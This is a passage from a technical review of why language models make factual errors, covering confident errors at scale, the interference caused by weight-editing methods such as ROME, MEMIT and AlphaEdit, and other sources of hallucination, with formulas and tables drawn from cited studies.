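Liang and colleagues also claim that confident errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters on 1,500 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and called an error confident if the entropy was below 0.1. The results for the Qwen2.5 family on TriviaQA were:

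| Parameters | Accuracy | Confident share of errors | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 14 billion | 68% | 21.2% | 6.8% |

The largest model made far fewer errors than the smallest, but it gave about 100 confident wrong answers, compared with about 4 from the smallest.

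The researchers explain this with the lead of the top token's logit over the runner-up's. In their models, entropy falls below 0.1 when this lead is greater than about 5. If the leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share above 5 is exp(−5/Δ̄). A formula of the form

C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

with a fitted c of 5.9 described 21 combinations of model and dataset fairly well, with an R² of 0.88. With an average lead of 1, it gives a confident share of 0.3%, and with an average lead of 3, it gives 14%.

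The formula connects two measures of confidence, so it would hold for any set of models with such a distribution, whatever their size. The claim about size depends on the finding that the average lead grows as models get larger. Within the Qwen family, it grew roughly as the cube root of the parameter count. The pattern is less consistent between families. At about 7 billion parameters, the confident share on TriviaQA was 2.5% for Falcon 3, 7.1% for Qwen2.5 and 20.2% for Mistral, so training also matters a great deal.

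The related claim that the geometric margin improves with scale has much less support. Liang and colleagues did not compute the margin for these 12 models. They base the claim on a small artificial network. As that network became 16 times wider, the ratio between the margins of unseen and learned items rose from 1.2 to 153, but accuracy fell from 90% to 55%. The network is therefore a poor stand-in for language models that become more accurate as they grow. To detect confident errors in the pretrained models, the researchers instead trained classifiers on the residual stream. These reached an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy, so the residual stream contained some information about these errors, but often not enough to detect them.

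A growing logit lead would make errors more confident whether they come from cross-talk, a misconception or a guess about an unknown entity.

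## What happens to other facts when MLP weights are changed?

If many facts share the same weights, correcting one fact should disturb others. Model editing tests this directly. Researchers change some of a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, then check its answers to other questions.

### One edit and its side effects

ROME, the editing method that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, changes the output matrix W of a single MLP layer. It treats W as an associative memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "France". ROME then uses gradient descent to find a new value v*, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "London".

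The edited matrix W′ should return v* for k* and change as little as possible for other keys. If the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, ROME minimises

‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, spell out the solution. Let C = KKᵀ, and assume that W was already the best fit to the stored facts, so that WC = VKᵀ. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint, the new matrix satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the constraint then determines Λ:

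W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, to every output. For another key k, that multiple is

p(k*, k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

A fact with an overlap of p = 0.05 therefore receives 5% of the edit, and only keys with p = 0 are safe.

Multiplying by C⁻¹ is the whitening described in the earlier section on capacity, and it corrects for activity that keys share. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two facts, with keys (2, 1) and (2, −1). The keys are similar because the first neuron is strongly active for both. But C has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so p = 0 and ROME can edit either fact without disturbing the other.

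The value p is the whitened kernel similarity divided by the edited key's similarity to itself, so edits can avoid side effects if there are as many stored keys as neurons. If there are more keys than neurons, some overlap between keys is unavoidable.

One small overlap does little harm. If an edit moves the margin between "Paris" and "London" by 6 logits, the margin for another fact with overlap p = 0.05 might move by about 0.3 logits. After 100 edits of equal size and overlap, in independent directions, the typical total change is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 times the effect of one edit, or about 3 logits. If all 100 push the same way, the total is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times that effect, or about 30 logits.

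### Overlap in pretrained models

Hu and colleagues extended the formula to lifelong editing, where a model receives one edit after another. After n edits, the output for key k has moved by

Σ p(k_i, k) (v_i − W_{i−1}k_i)

where W_{i−1} is the matrix just before edit i. An edited fact is disturbed only by later edits, so the earliest edits suffer most.

To measure the overlaps, the researchers chose 128 facts that 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families could all complete correctly. For every layer, they recorded the neuron activations at the last token of each subject, estimated C from Wikipedia text, and calculated p for all pairs of facts. Every layer of every model had non-zero overlaps. They averaged about zero and most were close to zero, but the distributions had heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest.

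Some of the largest overlaps probably occur because the two names end in the same token. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00, including "Vladimir Mayakovsky" with "Vladimir Bukovsky" and "Windows 8.1" with "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in such pairs are closely related, but the two names in every pair also end in the same letters or digits. GPT-J's first MLP layer works in parallel with attention, so its input depends only on the current token. If two names end in the same token, their keys are identical regardless of what the model has learned about them. An edit in that layer would affect both subjects, but this isn't evidence that the model lacked the space to store the two facts separately.

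The researchers also report that overlap decreases as models get larger. They infer this from the rising kurtosis of the overlap distribution, but kurtosis doesn't measure the size of the overlaps, since halving every overlap would leave it unchanged. The lists of the most similar pairs are more direct evidence. In the first layer, the fifteenth-largest overlap was 0.71 in GPT-2 Small and 0.13 in the larger GPT-J.

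Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason lifelong editing fails. They argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Interference from independent edits whose overlaps average zero would grow more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of edits. But the edits are not independent, because ROME calculates each correction from weights that earlier edits have changed. The corrections can therefore grow as the model deteriorates. When the researchers edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them. They did not compare facts with large overlaps to facts with small ones, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

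### Keeping edits away from stored facts

If overlap causes the damage, one remedy is to change W only in directions that no stored key uses. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK = 0. Replacing an edit Δ by ΔP gives

(W + ΔP)K = WK

so the outputs for all stored keys stay the same. They estimated the stored keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, and added a penalty to protect earlier edits.

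After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once across several layers. But the model's score on questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

A perfect projection may not exist, because facts share the same weights. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so 100,000 different keys will normally use every direction, and any edit will change the output for at least one of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the keys use very little as if they were unused. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that each AlphaEdit edit slightly changed the outputs for stored keys, and that these changes grew over 2,000 edits, often beyond those caused by MEMIT.

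The capacity formula gives a rough estimate of the unavoidable interference. For 100,000 keys and 14,336 neurons, the root-mean-square overlap between keys is at least 0.008. At that overlap, the interference from a single edit is tiny, but the interference from 2,000 independent edits of equal size would add up to about a third of the effect of one edit, and from 10,000 to about three quarters.

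Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

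Choosing between the old and new answers at random would give 50%, so nothing useful was left after 5,000 edits. Interference that builds up steadily would explain the collapse but not GPT-J's recovery. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 after only 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the edit.

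Later methods update the protected directions as edits accumulate. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates them after every edit. Liu and colleagues update them every 1,000 edits in BetaEdit and also penalise changes to the outputs for stored keys. They report that BetaEdit still works after 10,000 edits.

They also tested whether it matters which keys a method protects. Adding the keys of earlier edits to C made MEMIT's total weight change smaller and its edits more successful. Adding the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead also shrank the weight change somewhat, but the edits worked less well. This comparison is better evidence that edits interfere with each other than the collapse alone, because both versions restrain the weights but only the first protects the facts from earlier edits.

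### Is overlap enough to break a model?

Methods that make all their edits together perform much better than methods that make them one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits when making them one at a time, but edits made in a single batch still worked at 10,000, and the model kept its general abilities. Both approaches used the same facts, so the facts' keys should have overlapped to a similar degree, and overlap alone can't explain why the one-at-a-time edits failed.

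Editing facts in a batch differs from editing them one at a time because the batch calculation includes the overlaps between facts. Suppose two new facts need the same correction r and have an overlap of 0.5. When editing one at a time, the first edit adds r to fact 1 and 0.5r to fact 2. The second edit adds the missing 0.5r to fact 2, but it also adds 0.25r to fact 1, which now has 1.25r. Solving for both edits together makes each one two thirds the size of that first edit. Each fact then gets 2r/3 from its own edit and r/3 from the other, for a total of r.

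Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that gives the same weights as making all the edits in one batch. It stores a running total of the key products and uses it at each edit to correct the effects of earlier ones. The match is exact for a single layer, apart from rounding errors, but only approximate when edits to one layer change the keys of the next. They also proved upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that protect the keys of earlier edits, and stays constant for the new method.

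With this method, Qwen3-8B ranked the new answer first for 98.8% of edited facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. For reworded questions, the success rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. The gradual decline is consistent with limited space in the weights, but the sudden collapse of earlier methods seems to come mostly from how they combine edits.

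Some of the damage may also be more general than interference between facts. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes it to distortion of the weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the input and output directions in which the matrix has its strongest effects. Filtering out the parts of each edit that disturb these directions improved both the edits and the model's general abilities. Such distortion could harm a model's grammar or reasoning as well as its recall.

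### Replacing the whole MLP

An edit could also replace the whole MLP with one trained from scratch. Garcia and colleagues tested this on the small book-and-author transformer from the earlier section, whose MLP had 512 neurons. They changed up to 10% of the authors, trained a new MLP on the complete revised list, and swapped it in without adjusting the rest of the model.

The table gives the results of editing 1,638 facts. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the edited facts, on rewordings of them, and on the unedited facts.

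| Method | Edited facts | Reworded | Unedited facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper's introduction says that earlier methods fall to about 30%, which does not match these detailed results.)

MEMIT and ROME both score close to zero. MEMIT preserved the old facts but made almost none of the changes, while ROME made most of the changes but lost nearly all the other facts. With 512 neurons, the output matrix can meet at most 512 independent requirements exactly. Even when only 328 facts changed, which is below that limit, ROME got every edited fact right but kept only 0.9% of the others. AlphaEdit balanced editing and preservation much better at that size, scoring 92.4%.

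Editing methods seem to work better when the MLP has more neurons. In a second test, the transformer used an MLP with 1,024 neurons whose weights came from the researchers' construction instead of gradient descent. The best of the earlier methods scored 84.7% with 10% of the facts changed. Less crowding would explain the higher score, but so might the different arrangement of the weights.

MLP swapping shows that the layer could store the revised facts and that the rest of the transformer could use them. The earlier methods failed because they adjusted only the output weights and did not have the complete list of facts. Swapping uses that list, so the comparison is uneven, and the method is not yet practical for pretrained models, for which no such list exists.

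### Fine-tuning on new facts

Most developers update models by fine-tuning, which continues training on new text. Its effect on W resembles a ROME edit without the correction for shared activity. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a gradient step of size η on one fact changes W by

−η g k*ᵀ

The output for another key k then changes by (k* · k)/‖k*‖² times the change at k*. For the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), this fraction is 3/5, so fine-tuning would pass on 60% of the change, while ROME passes on none. Further training on the other fact could repair the damage.

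In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, fine-tuning damaged other facts. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answers a higher probability than the old ones 83% of the time, but its score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 46.6%. With ROME, the score on similar subjects was almost as low, at 49.4%, so ROME's correction did not protect the model over a long series of edits.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a more common form of fine-tuning. They trained a model to answer questions about both facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more answers that contradicted its earlier knowledge, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language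 models learn facts?* that fine-tuning on new knowledge quickly damaged a model's existing memories.

Interference would explain both results, but so would a change in the model's behaviour. A model trained on answers it hasn't stored may learn to produce plausible answers without relying on what it has stored. If interference is the cause, it should do most harm to facts whose keys resemble those of the new facts, and a larger memory should reduce the harm. If the model has learned to guess, its answers to unrelated questions should also get worse, and a larger memory might not help.

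Liang and colleagues found that larger adapters made borrowed codes more common, which supports guessing as the explanation. But this finding concerns invented entities, for which the model had no stored answer to overwrite. Fine-tuning could both encourage guessing about unknown subjects and overwrite facts about known ones.

### Does an edit show where a fact is stored?

The layers that ROME edits were chosen using causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether tracing shows which layers are best to edit. It compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer for a given fact with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of which layer the tracing pointed to.

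Additive recall could explain why an edit can succeed at a layer that causal tracing doesn't identify. Suppose three MLP layers add 3, 2 and 0 to the logit of "Paris", and nothing to that of "London". Causal tracing would identify the first two layers. But an edit that makes the third layer add 6 to the logit of "London" would change the answer, even though that layer never stored the fact. So a successful edit shows that a layer can override the answer, but doesn't show that the original answer came from that layer.

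In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Phillip Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue for editing the MLP layers that retrieve a subject's attributes, instead of choosing components only by their effect on the output. Changes to those layers held up better when the questions took a different form, and were harder to reverse by retraining. This fits the example, where an edit to the third layer leaves the original contributions to "Paris" in place, so a new wording that weakens the edit could bring the old answer back.

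## Which factual errors have causes other than overlapping storage?

A language model with unlimited room for facts would still make factual errors, because its training text leaves out most facts about the world and what it contains can be misleading. These errors can look just like errors from cross-talk, because the wrong answer is often a real date or capital.

### Facts missing from the training text

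In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They argue that pretraining produces such falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid plausible statements and E the set of false ones. Half of the judging test comes from the training distribution p, and the other half consists of random members of E. To use a language model as the judge, we count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the model misjudges a share e of the test, it generates falsehoods with a probability of at least

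2e − |V|/|E| − δ

Here A is the set of statements above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to A.

The bound follows from counting both kinds of misjudgement. Each false statement in A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these statements with a total probability at least equal to their share of E. The valid statements outside A have a total probability of 1 − p(A) in the training text, which differs by at most δ from the model's probability of generating something outside A. Each of these valid statements has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's probability outside A. The rest comes from false statements.

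When the model answers questions, the middle term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so this term is only 0.5%. If the model misjudges 20% of the test and δ is zero, at least 39% of its answers are false.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the statements in A a total probability of 70% when the training text gave them 80%, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" generates no falsehoods, but its δ is large. Further training can change how often the model declines to answer, so the bound doesn't make errors inevitable after that training.

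The proof doesn't involve neurons or attention. The architecture matters only through e, and too much cross-talk in an MLP layer would be one reason for a high e. The inequality is therefore compatible with interference, but it also covers errors that no amount of storage could prevent.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate these unavoidable errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once, leaving out refusals. Suppose 20 out of 100 statements about birthdays concern people who appear once, and the other 80 concern people who appear repeatedly. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. With N training examples and a singleton rate of r, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

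r − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. With r = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

The theorem uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many others the text leaves out. It doesn't imply that models forget the facts that appear once. A model that stored every example perfectly would still have to guess the missing birthdays, so a wider MLP would not help.

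The expected error is a plausible answer that changes between attempts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Rewards for guessing

Developers could train a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining.

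Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, but also gives 36 false answers.

The researchers propose stating a threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

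In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. This creates an incentive to guess, but measuring how many errors it causes would require training the same model with and without credit for declining. The neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to over-compliance already predicted false answers in base models, so rewards during later training probably aren't the only reason models guess.

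### Too little memory to reject every falsehood

Missing facts explain uncertain guesses better than confident ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation for confident errors. They assume that the model has seen every true fact in training and that every other statement counts as false. In this setting, the model's only task is to tell true statements from false ones with limited memory.

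Suppose n random facts lie among a vastly larger number of plausible statements, and the model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of its confidence on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. Guo and Li prove that the model needs at least

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

bits of memory per fact, with logarithms to base 2, as the facts become a vanishing share of all statements. They call this a rate-distortion theorem, because it relates the amount of memory to the size of the errors.

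When the loss is −ln x for a fact with confidence x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact, the solution that needs the least memory gives every fact the same high confidence x*. It also gives x* to a fraction q of the non-facts, and 0 to the rest. This solution needs log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

A search through random rules explains this memory requirement. If each rule accepts a fraction q of all statements, the chance that a given rule accepts all n facts is qⁿ. Finding one that does takes about 1/qⁿ attempts, and recording which rule it was takes n log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) bits per fact. With 3 bits per fact, the rule accepts one non-fact in eight. Each further bit per fact halves that fraction, but no finite number of bits reduces it to zero when the number of possible statements is unlimited.

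If x* is 0.9, no confidence threshold can reject the accepted non-facts without also rejecting the facts. Forgetting some facts instead would make the loss infinite, because −ln x is infinite at a confidence of 0. The result therefore depends on the choice of loss. For yes-or-no decisions, accepting every fact and one non-fact in 1,024 takes 10 bits per fact, whereas forgetting half the facts reduces this to about 4 bits.

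Even with 10 bits, a model can still make confident errors about invented people. If it accepts non-facts independently of one another, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting each of the 365 possible birthdays for an invented person. It would then be confident of at least one date for about 30% of invented people.

Guo and Li tested the theory on small two-layer transformers that had to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models had between 0.58 and 2.18 parameters per string. As predicted, they gave many non-facts the same high confidence as the facts, although the confidence scores for both groups spread out when the training loss gave facts little weight. The models used about 12% more information, measured by KL divergence, than the theoretical minimum for their losses. Giving facts more weight improved recall but also made the models accept more non-facts.

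The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 random numbers or the ISBNs of real books. The results were 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the ISBNs' familiar structure made little difference. Doubling the adapters' size raised the stored information from about 2.8 to 3.6 bits per fact. These adapters changed attention matrices, and the small transformers grew in every part, so neither experiment isolates the effect of MLP width.

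Both experiments trained the models on labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining rarely provides. The experiments are good evidence for the theorem's predictions about judging statements, but weaker evidence about how a language model chooses an answer.

Cross-talk also gets worse when memory is scarce, but it depends on how the weights store the facts. The earlier idealised layer made errors that a better arrangement of the same weights could correct. The rate-distortion theorem applies to every arrangement, and it does not imply that the accepted falsehoods resemble a stored fact. In a real network, overlap might still determine which falsehoods the model accepts.

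A model may also have much less capacity for rare facts than its total size suggests. Guo and Li describe an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times, a model with about 253 million parameters got only about 40% right, and one with 7.2 million parameters got almost none right. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model could have stored more than 1,200 bits per profile, so its total size was probably not the limit. Guo and Li argue that models use their capacity for frequent patterns first.

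### Guessing from the relation alone

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has learned only part of the question. Nichani and colleagues analysed the order in which a simplified attention model learns facts. If there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for the relations grow first. The model then ignores the subject and predicts

p(answer | relation)

For the capital of France, it would choose a capital at random, in proportion to how often each occurs as an answer.

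The model learns relations before subjects because each relation appears in far more training examples than any single subject. The researchers trained the model on 16 subjects and four relations with eight possible answers each. The loss began at about 3.5, the value for a random guess among all 32 answers. It then stayed for a while near 2.1, the value for a random guess among the eight answers to the right relation, before falling to zero. An attention head with ordinary softmax and random token vectors showed a similar plateau.

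Overlap can't explain the first model's errors, because its token vectors were perpendicular. A pretrained model might still be at this stage for a rare subject when training ends, but the experiment did not test that. The models had no MLP layer, so it's also unknown whether a wider MLP layer would shorten the stage.

These errors are the reverse of gating failures, because the model gets the relation right but the subject wrong.

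### Misleading associations

Words that often occur together in the training text can also pull a model towards a wrong answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measure this pull with

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output) ]

where o is a piece of the answer and s is a subsequence, meaning some of the prompt's tokens in their original order but possibly with gaps. If the subsequences occur independently, the log probability of an answer is its usual log probability plus the sum of these associations.

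In one of their examples, the prompt asks Olmo-7B to name a singer born in New York, and Elvis Crespo would be a correct answer. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film. Suppose the two names are otherwise equally common, and the original prompt has a total association of 5 with Crespo and 3 with John. If the extra sentence adds 4 for John, his total rises to 7, and the wrong name becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the right one. Such sums are approximate because the independence assumption can't be exactly true: "New York" is part of "born in New York".

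Sun and colleagues tried to find which words in a prompt lead to a false answer by searching for subsequences that produced it again when the rest of the prompt changed. Keeping half of the tokens reproduced the false answer 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. The best standard attribution methods reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

For Olmo, the researchers could also search the training text. They calculated how often documents containing the trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. That is fairly strong evidence that the data contributed to these errors, although it doesn't show which weights store the association.

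A reproducible trigger alone would not rule out cross-talk, because words in the prompt can also bring the MLP's input closer to another stored key. But a model with perfectly separate storage could still learn an association or a false statement from its training text. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models repeated errors from their training data.

### False generalisation from new facts

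Fine-tuning can create new associations from very few examples. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. Everyone in a group shared one attribute, such as living in Paris. For 20% of each group, the training data also included a second attribute, such as speaking French. The researchers then tested whether the models would apply the second attribute to the rest of the group.

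When the link between city and language was true in the real world, the expected answer's average rank among ten candidates was between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is the best. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between a person's country and programming language, but less consistently, with average ranks from 0.15 to 4.55.

A model that had learned only which five candidates were the right type of answer would have an average rank of 2. Of the 20 results for arbitrary links, 17 were better, but some only slightly. Since the people were invented, these answers were unsupported rather than false. The same behaviour would produce factual errors about real people.

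Huang and colleagues trace this to a preference in gradient descent for weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, while Raul lives in Paris and his programming language is unknown. With one row per person and one column per attribute, their scores are

[1 1]
[1 x]

The nuclear norm is 2.24 if x = 0 and 2 if x = 1, so the preference for a smaller nuclear norm favours giving Raul Java as well. The sum of the squared entries is smallest at x = 0, so minimising that sum would favour leaving the attribute out.

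A one-layer attention model learned such links when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when a single matrix replaced their product. The model had no MLP layer, and its token vectors didn't overlap because each token had its own dimension. False generalisation can therefore occur without a shortage of space. It may also contribute to the errors that Gekhman and colleagues found after fine-tuning on new facts.

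### Errors in long calculations

Some factual questions require a calculation instead of a stored answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The task is hard partly because models receive fragments such as "EEP" instead of single letters.

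Attention can also cause errors when a task repeats the same step many times. Suppose a head counts matching tokens by giving every position equal weight. With k matches among n tokens, its output is k/n, so one more match changes it by 1/n. An error of 0.01 would not matter with ten tokens, where each match adds 0.1, but it could change the answer with 100 tokens, where each match adds 0.01.

Small errors can also add up over successive steps. If each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total reaches 0.5 after 50 steps, enough to round a whole number to the wrong neighbour. If the errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.01, reaching that total takes about 2,500 steps. In both cases, a model could be almost perfect on short inputs and then fail beyond a certain length. These calculations are idealised, but if errors do build up this way, the model's answer should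 often be close to the right one, and extra storage for facts shouldn't help.

### Signs of each cause

A single wrong answer is rarely enough to identify its cause. Varying the MLP's width or how often a fact appears in training would distinguish some of the explanations, but few experiments have done this. In the table, ✓ marks a cell with direct experimental evidence, often from small or artificial models, and P marks a cell whose entry follows from a proof. The other cells contain untested predictions or open questions.

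| Cause | Likely wrong answer | Confidence | Does a wider MLP help? | Does more exposure to the fact help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-talk | Answer to a similar question | Low or high | Yes ✓ | Yes, if the fact is weakly stored |
| Fact missing from the training text | Plausible answer that varies between attempts | Low in a calibrated model, but sometimes high after fine-tuning ✓ | No P | Yes |
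| Reward for guessing | Best guess instead of "I don't know" | Low or high | No | Yes, by improving the guess |
| Too little memory to reject falsehoods | Arbitrary false statement | As high as for facts ✓ | Probably, if it adds usable memory | Unclear; more weight on facts improves recall but admits more falsehoods ✓ |
| Guessing from the relation | Another subject's answer ✓ | Spread over typical answers ✓ | Unknown | Yes ✓ |
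| Misleading association | Answer linked to other words in the prompt ✓ | High if one association dominates | Unknown | Probably |
| False statement in the training text | The same falsehood ✓ | Often high | No | Probably, if the text is correct |
| False generalisation | Answer learned for people with a shared attribute ✓ | Often near the top of the ranking ✓ | Probably not | Probably |
| Accumulated attention error | Value close to the right one | Unknown | Probably not | No, if each calculation is new |
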